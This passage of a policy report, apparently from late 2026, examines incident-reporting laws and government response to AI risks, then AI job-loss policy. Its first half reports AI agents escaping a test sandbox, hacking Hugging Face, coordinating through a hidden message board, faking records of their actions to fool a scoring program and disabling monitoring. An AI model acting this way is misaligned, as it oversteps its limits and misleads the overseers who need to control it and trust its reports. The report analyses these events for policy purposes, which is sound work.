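The figure for the California penalty comes from the law firm O'Melveny. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's maximum penalties were ten times higher before the amendments. The European fines can be much larger, since 3 per cent of annual turnover is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

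The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to submit a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm.

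In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay hardly matters for the break-ins, because testing how well a model can hack is not a listed use.

California's definition of a critical safety incident matters most, since New York and Illinois adopted it too. It covers four situations:

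- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
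- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of a very dangerous model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria for international incidents, officials would treat an uncontained theft of this kind as urgent and escalate it at once.

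### Applying the laws to the break-ins

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied California's definition to the attack on Hugging Face in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The attack had not injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply, and the attack would have had to meet all of that clause's conditions.

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
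|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear in July. METR later found that some agents had faked records of their actions, but to fool a scoring program |
| It used them to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear. The agents escaped the sandbox through a software flaw, which need not involve deception |
| This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour | Probably. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception |
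| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Hardest to show, because the actual harm was so far from the law's threshold |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to tests meant to bring out the deception itself, so Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better. Both readings lead to much the same result.

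California's officials agreed that OpenAI did not have to report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings about the faked records later that month. The law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

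Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a report only once the developer can establish both that a model deceived someone and that it has become more dangerous. Officials often need a report to find these things out. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report anything unexpected that reveals advanced hacking or biological abilities, or a failure of safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. In response to criticism, the Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair concern, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one, but the attack on Hugging Face was hardly trivial.

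Shorter deadlines would not have solved the problem. The table shows when each report would have been due if all three sets of rules had been in force and covered the events. The deadlines run from OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when staff found agents using a secret message board, and from 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Counting from 27 June | Counting from 20 July |
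|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before every date in the right-hand column. The dates in the middle column are more useful for judging whether a report could have come before the attack. New York's deadline would have fallen 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and California's a day after. But a law would have required such an early report only if it covered near misses, because nothing outside OpenAI appeared to be damaged on 27 June.

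The office could also have been warned through two other channels under SB 53. Any member of the public can report an incident, so Hugging Face could have done so, although the office is only required to review developers' reports. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This channel was more relevant because OpenAI's test was internal. However, a company that makes few assessments will not have much to report, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly.

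#### Europe's research exemption

The main European argument is about when the AI Act applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. This seems to cover a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The exemption may not cover every model involved. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could not describe all the testing as work on an unreleased product. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did end up in real computers. In the Act, that phrase means deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside one. The Code of Practice also covers risk management during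 development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

Even without the exemption, the Commission would have to show that the attack caused one of the listed harms. The copying of private data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the Commission would need more evidence to call it serious harm to property. In July 2026 the Commission also could not yet fine a provider of general-purpose models.

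### Lawsuits and inquiries

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on whether the attack was reportable under SB 53.

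Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants a court to order changes in how the company works and to take away any profits from the practices he describes. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer, but the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

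The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The company had disclosed 27. If the complaint is right, investigators learned in a few weeks of at least 50 incidents that had not become public through the reporting law or the company's own disclosures.

OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also lists what OpenAI says it has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. The suit cites some of OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring. Bonta has good reason to use that evidence, but another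 developer could conclude that it is safer to publish less. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under voluntary reporting, cooperative companies attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

Other authorities have moved more slowly. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. By mid-October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation could settle how far the research exemption extends.

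In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a reporting law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Federal plans

In October 2026, the federal government responded to the break-ins by publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It came from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer systems. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The document recommends ten voluntary practices in five stages.

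| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring tools |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents start again |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

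The guidance defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions are far broader than California's. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox, so their first access to the internet in May would probably have counted as a control incident. The staff who saw the alert on 27 June would have had a category for it. If OpenAI had followed the guidance, they would also have had a severity score and a rehearsed response.

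An agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker falls outside the definition, because the attacker instructed it. The distinction helps engineers look for the cause, but a victim may not know for days whether an agent acted on its own. Requiring anyone to settle that question before reporting would be a mistake.

Several of the detailed recommendations address what went wrong in July. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict their internet access and build ways to stop them quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. The "recover" stage would have been the most useful, because OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without understanding the message board.

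#### The cyber plan

If an AI agent caused a national emergency by attacking computers, the US government would probably turn to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes the plan's six levels of severity.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
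| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable impact on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives |

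Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would manage the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would help the victims, and intelligence officials would analyse the attacker.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably have rated level 2, since it could have spread to many developers but did not. Nobody could have learned from the rating how to stop the agents. The plan's division of labour suits attacks by humans, whom the FBI can try to identify and arrest. When the attackers are AI agents, somebody also has to get the developer to switch off a model, and none of the roles that Matthews describes includes that job. OpenAI switched off a model voluntarily in July. The plan does not seem to anticipate a developer that disagrees about the danger or cannot find all the copies of its model.

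#### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before the standards are set.

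California could have had compulsory annual outside audits much earlier, but in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them along with a way to shut models down. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face. In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill could give people a false sense of security by focusing on only the largest and most expensive models. The agents in the July attack ran on that kind of model, which weakens his argument. Nobody can know, however, whether auditors would have spotted the flaws in OpenAI's sandbox.

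### The PHP emergency

An emergency in October 2026 showed how much faster governments can react when they already have the powers they need. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web. TechTarget later reported that news of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

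CISA gave federal agencies only days to install fixes for critical PHP bugs (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*). The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, already has the power to order civilian agencies to repair dangerous flaws, so no new law was needed. The order could not bind private companies, which run most websites, so they had to decide for themselves whether to install the fixes.

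By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, which is some evidence that the danger was real, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. As with Y2K, the quiet outcome does not show whether the rush was necessary. Attackers may have found the flaws harder to use than people feared, or the important sites may have been fixed in time.

CISA had advantages that it would lack with a runaway AI agent. A fix existed on the first day, agencies knew which computers they owned, and the order went to people who had to obey it.

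After outages hit airports, banks and government systems in November, former White House technology chief Theresa Payton told Matthews that organisations must choose between patching "at machine speed", which can break essential systems, and staying open to attack. An emergency order is safer if agencies have practised installing fixes and can undo one that goes wrong.

### From a report to a response

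The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, warns that "reporting is not response", and SB 53 illustrates the difference. Under the law's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may review reports and pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary without company names. The section does not let the office inspect a developer's records or stop a test.

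A developer's report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI. An official who received such a report on 20 July would not have known how the agents got out, whether any were still running or when OpenAI planned to restart its tests. New York's regulator can at least write more detailed rules.

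Wasil and colleagues described this gap in 2024, two years before the break-ins. They examined three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control while helping with AI research, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get past a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first, some of the developer's employees see the danger but do not know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline run by people who understand AI. They also proposed a dedicated emergency unit and inspectors based inside the companies, as inspectors are in nuclear power stations.

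Resident inspectors would have helped most in 2026, because they could have seen the alert of 27 June without waiting for a report. They would also have needed someone to call, so the proposals for a hotline, an emergency unit and clear responsibilities need to be adopted together. Adopting only the cheapest of them would achieve little.

By November 2025 much of this was still missing. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, found that technical expertise remained concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It urged the government to connect the agencies that would respond together in an emergency, hold regular exercises with companies, and review incidents. CNAS accepted voluntary information sharing for the time being, but wanted officials to draft a compulsory system in case the voluntary one failed.

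#### Finding people in time

A government with the right powers also needs people who know how to use them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* studied how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts. It described seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years, including AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and military systems that accidentally escalate a conflict. Government teams with the right skills are often small and overstretched, and most of the experts work outside government.

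Existing law allows agencies to borrow staff from universities and other organisations or hire consultants for short periods. But hiring typically takes months, and security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules add delay. The institute recommends a reserve corps of experts who get their clearances in advance. It also suggests contracts that cost little until an agency activates them.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with than paperwork. The people who best understand a failing model usually work for the company that built it and may own its shares. A government that called on them would get quick answers, but from people with a stake in them. Experts from rival developers have interests too, and the company may not want them to see its code. A reserve of experts would need enough academics and independent testers to check what company engineers say.

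Recent staff cuts have made the government more dependent on outsiders. American news outlets widely reported that CISA lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, in 2025. A commentary in Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. The evidence does not show that the cuts slowed any particular response, and CISA still acted quickly on PHP and helped write the October guidance. But telling agencies to install an available patch takes far fewer specialists than investigating hundreds of AI agents while advising hospitals and power companies.

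### The case for voluntary measures

The Trump administration has argued since early 2025 that heavy regulation is itself a danger. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that February that restricting AI too much "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The administration also objects to a patchwork of state laws. Reporting deadlines, for example, are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Trump has not rejected rules altogether, saying in July 2025 that AI brings peril as well as progress and that rules "have to be smart".

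Voluntary measures are also quick to introduce. The three federal bodies published guidance on AI agents within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it takes effect more than 18 months later, and its definition may not cover such an attack. Agencies can revise guidance whenever AI agents do something new, while a legislature has to pass another law. AEI similarly argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so state laws should require openness by making companies publish their safety commitments and keep them. This goes further than the Accord.

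Companies may drop voluntary measures when they become expensive. CNAS, which shares the administration's aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI, expected voluntary information sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose by being open. It pointed out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades, so an industry can lose more from a disaster than from sensible rules. The lawsuit against OpenAI has since made candour riskier for every developer. A duty to report would at least apply to cautious and careless companies alike.

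SB 53 lets California accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, as long as the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter. The federal document does not have to be binding when issued, but once a developer tells California that it will follow the federal standard, failing to do so breaks state law.

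## Job losses from AI: a slow disruption

The deadlines in the California, New York and EU reporting laws all run from an incident, but job losses from AI may never produce one. If an accountancy firm buys an AI system and hires four trainees next year instead of ten, it dismisses nobody, and the six people it would otherwise have hired never find out.

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Evidence was growing that young people were finding it harder to get the kinds of jobs AI can do, but economists disagreed about how much of this AI had caused.

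### What official figures can show

Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households to learn who is working or looking for work, and surveys employers to count jobs. Neither survey records whether AI was the reason a job disappeared. The household survey also includes too few people to give reliable figures for small groups, such as paralegals in their early twenties.

The headline figures come out within weeks, but the Bureau often revises them. In December 2026 it cut its earlier job counts for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Detailed figures take much longer. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) came out in November 2026, but its official data on employment by age, industry and state ended in 2025. There are no household figures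 for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey.

The unemployment rate can also fall when people give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes November's small fall to workers leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Ageing and lower immigration explain some of that decline, so it does not measure AI's effects either.

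### Newer sources

Researchers connect job figures with AI by rating each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or help with. One widely used measure counts the tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Another, from Anthropic, counts the tasks for which people already use Claude at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) added an official classification in August.

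Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI will not necessarily lose them, since employers may want more workers when AI makes each one faster. Usage data from one developer also leave out what people do with its competitors' models, and the developer chooses what to publish.

Payroll records are the quickest new source of data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a monthly dashboard this year built on records from ADP, which runs payrolls for one in six American workers. The monthly *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts new claims for unemployment benefit by how exposed the claimant's old occupation is to AI.

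Some lawmakers would track job losses from AI by asking employers about them. A plan described in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* would require employers to be more open when AI is "a substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Another bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, takes a voluntary approach, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

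Employers would probably not give reliable answers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. A company that fears bad publicity may blame weak sales, and one that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer ticked the box. A layoff report would also miss the accountancy firm, because it laid nobody off.

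### What the studies find

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the ADP records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the most exposed group 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other group. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

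About half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the other occupations, and most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, so the figure does not mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

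Meng and Chen tested whether the pattern is new. In official employer records, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell about 13 per cent in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025, and rose about 9 per cent in other industries. Workers aged 35 to 44 also did slightly worse in exposed industries. After subtracting that difference, Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 16 per cent for the young. They ran the same calculation for the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI existed, and found falls of about 15 and 18 per cent.

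So a gap of this size does not by itself show that AI is the cause. But in those recessions older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, which they have not clearly done this time. The household survey gave a relative fall of 12 per cent by one method and 2 per cent by another, so anyone who relied on it alone could report a large effect or almost none.

Other studies find little sign of job losses. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues found no surge in unemployment claims across California up to May 2026, though claims did rise among graduates from exposed occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area. A Danish study that Meng and Chen cite found no decline in early-career jobs as a result of workplaces adopting AI.

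Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about new graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among them in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13 per cent less.

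Both could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. It also covers only the most exposed subjects, while Fairlie and Wu mostly look at graduates as a whole. Entry-level work in exposed occupations has probably become scarcer in the United States, but AI could account for anywhere from very little to most of the decline. To narrow that range, researchers need records from individual employers showing when each adopted AI and whom it hired, replaced or dismissed afterwards.

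### Slowing, taxing or steering adoption

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the policy options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". The first two are mainly prevention.

Slowing adoption lets retirements absorb more of the job losses. In an occupation of 1 million people, perhaps 30,000 retire each year. If AI removes 300,000 of the jobs over ten years, employers can make the cuts without dismissing anyone. If it removes them in two years, retirements cover 60,000 and the other 240,000 people need new work. But the slower path leaves almost no openings for young people for a decade, and payroll data suggest that roughly this is already happening. Slowing adoption also delays cheaper services for everyone else, and it is hard to enforce when an employee can open a chatbot on a phone. A country with a shrinking labour force may also need the extra output.

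A tax on AI would discourage employers from replacing people and raise money for those they replace. Supporters can point out that the American tax system now favours software over workers. An employer pays 7.65 per cent payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 for someone who earns $60,000, but pays no such tax on a software subscription that does the same work. It is hard to decide what to tax, however, because the same AI system may replace one clerk and make another twice as productive. A business could also move the work abroad. Cutting payroll tax and raising taxes on profits would reduce the bias without requiring a definition of AI, but it would not target the employers who cut the most jobs.

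Steering means encouraging AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, favours this, along with stronger bargaining power for workers. The ADP data give steering some support, because employment was flat or rising where people used AI to complement their work. But officials would have to predict which products will help workers. One study that Meng and Chen cite links a popular coding assistant to more hiring of junior programmers, even though such tools look like an obvious threat to them. The next version of a product that helps workers may also replace them. When buying AI themselves, governments could at least favour products that help workers, since a wrong guess there does limited damage.

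### Payments that start by themselves

The main American programme for people who lose their jobs is unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a worker's wages, usually for up to 26 weeks. States run it, and benefits vary widely. It suits workers who will soon find a similar job better than those whose occupation is shrinking. Graduates who have never been hired generally don't qualify, because eligibility depends on past wages.

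The system also struggles with sudden demand. In the spring of 2020, new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, more than nine times the previous record. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by NELP, a workers' rights group that helped with the response, says it was by then too late for thorough reform. Congress improvised emergency programmes that "did nothing to fix the underlying problems", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025).

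Automatic payments don't have to wait for Congress to act. The Extended Benefits programme already adds 13 weeks of benefits, and sometimes 20, in states where unemployment is high and rising. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would allow 52 weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That is a high threshold, which the national rate did not pass until March 2009 in the recession that began in December 2007.

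#### The Sahm rule

A rule based on how fast unemployment is rising can respond sooner. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed one in 2019 so that the government could send money to households at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate for the latest three months was at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average from the previous 12 months.

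In this invented example, the lowest three-month average of the previous year was 4.1 per cent.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above 4.1 | Payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4.3% | – | – | – |
| August | 4.4% | – | – | – |
| September | 4.6% | 4.43% | 0.33 | No |
| October | 4.8% | 4.60% | 0.50 | Yes |

The October rate comes out in early November, so payments could start before Christmas. The rule has also given a false alarm. The figures for July 2024 triggered it, partly because immigrants were joining the labour force faster than they found jobs, but no recession followed.

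For AI, the bigger worry is that the rule will miss job losses. In November 2026 the 6.9 million unemployed made up 4.0 per cent of the labour force, so the labour force was about 172 million people and the rule's threshold of half a percentage point was about 860,000 people. Suppose an occupation with 2 million workers loses a quarter of its jobs within a year. If all 500,000 people keep looking for work, the national rate rises by only 0.29 points. If 250,000 of them take worse jobs and 100,000 give up looking, the remaining 150,000 add 0.09 points, far below the threshold.

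A government could set a separate trigger for each occupation using benefit claims, as California's tracker does. But counts for single occupations are smaller and noisier, and the results depend on how exposure to AI is measured. In the tracker's September update, average claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4 per cent on one measure and 9.1 per cent on another. Occupational triggers would also miss people who were never hired. The Century Foundation has instead proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it to decide who gets help. The United States has long experience of helping people according to why they lost their jobs.

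### Trade Adjustment Assistance

President John F. Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs, and in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and longer benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports. According to Leibenluft, the rules were so strict that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974. The Reagan administration tightened them again, and the approval rate dropped from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years.

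Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre had to file a petition. A federal investigator then decided whether the workers had lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer had moved work abroad. Most recipients had worked in factories, because service workers did not qualify until 2009.

Some investigators were stricter than others, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers depending on who handled their case. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used these differences to estimate the programme's causal effect, following about 300,000 workers for up to ten years. Those who trained gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest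 from working more.

The yearly gain disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because the new skills had gone out of date. Hyman estimated the programme's annual rate of return at between zero and 9.1 per cent, so it may have only just covered its costs.

Critics had long called the programme useless. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research and a partner, which compared recipients with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found no improvement in employment. Hyman points out that those workers lost their jobs just before the 2008 recession, and that the evaluation followed them for only four years, two or three of which could be spent in training. People who choose to retrain may also differ from those who don't in ways that matching cannot correct for. His design handles that problem better, though his sample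 consists mostly of stand-alone factories in 24 states and Washington, D.C.

Even if the programme worked for those who used it, few people did. Petitions between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and officials approved those covering about 5.2 million, or 63 per cent. The 2012 evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 per cent of eligible workers used the programme. If that rate held throughout, 1.3 to 2.3 million people got help in 42 years. The country lost about 6 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2016 alone, and economists have attributed 2 million or more job losses, in factories and elsewhere, to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011.

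In a 2013 study of American regions, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut yearly household earnings by about $550 per adult. Total government payments rose by only about $58 per person, of which Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents. Disability benefits rose by more than $8, so many people hurt by the trade shock got help from a programme designed for illness.

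The main lesson for AI is to avoid making workers prove why they lost their jobs. Customs officers record imports, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the tasks an employer has handed to AI, so an investigator would have even less evidence. Paying anyone who loses a long-held job would be quicker, but it would cost more and would include people who would have found work without help. Leibenluft also stresses speed and a budget that can grow with job losses.

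Retraining carries over less well to job losses from AI. A laid-off aircraft worker in the 2000s could train as a medical assistant and expect the occupation to last. Nobody can promise that office work will last now, and the gains from retraining could fade in less than ten years. Hyman left open whether his results apply to automation. Wage insurance depends less on predicting which skills will last. After 2009 the trade programme offered it to workers over 50, paying half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year for two years.

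### What governments have in place in late 2026

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and only workers approved before then still get help. Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills specifically about AI and jobs. GovAI describes them as mostly about collecting data and supporting training. None of the larger American proposals had become law by early December 2026.

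| Phase | In place in the United States | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | No federal tax or limit on AI adoption to protect jobs | Brakes and steers of the kind Brookings describes |
| Monitoring | Monthly labour statistics; official exposure categories; the California tracker; the Stanford and ADP dashboard | Reporting of layoffs in which AI played a part; better federal data |
| Reaction | State unemployment insurance; Extended Benefits | Up to 52 weeks of benefits; help for people in listed occupations; block grants to states |

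The European Union's standing European Globalisation Adjustment Fund can pay for retraining and job-search help when at least 200 people lose their jobs in a restructuring, including one caused by automation. Governments have to apply for the money after the layoffs, and an employer that just stops hiring would not qualify.

The block grants are a conservative alternative to Wyden's bill. AEI's *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears* argues that an open-ended federal entitlement would add to the national debt and give states less reason to prevent fraud. The paper proposes merging 70 smaller programmes, worth more than $115 billion a year, into grants that states could spend on retraining or relocation. States could move faster than Congress, but a capped grant would not grow as job losses rose, and money that already supports other people would have to cover displaced workers too.

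The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead proposes strengthening unemployment insurance now, for people who lose a job for any reason. That would help even if AI destroys few jobs. Without this change, most people laid off in a wave of AI job cuts in 2027 would get at most 26 weeks of partial pay, and Congress would have to legislate the rest of the response while the claims came in, as it did in 2020.

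## Delay, false alarms and spending: what the cases have in common

How long a government can safely wait depends on how quickly the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. Britain's Covid-19 infections were doubling every few days in March 2020, so a single week mattered a great deal. If Congress spends six months writing a response to AI job losses, some people will go six months without help, but the number who need it is unlikely to grow that fast.

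The table compares the main cases and adds Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that collapsed in March 2023. Several entries are judgements, especially those in the last column.

| Case | Warning time | Speed of growth | Reversible? | Who held the information | Phase that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 fault | Years, with a known date | All at once on the date | Mostly, within days | Owners and suppliers of the systems | None clearly, though prevention may have cost too much |
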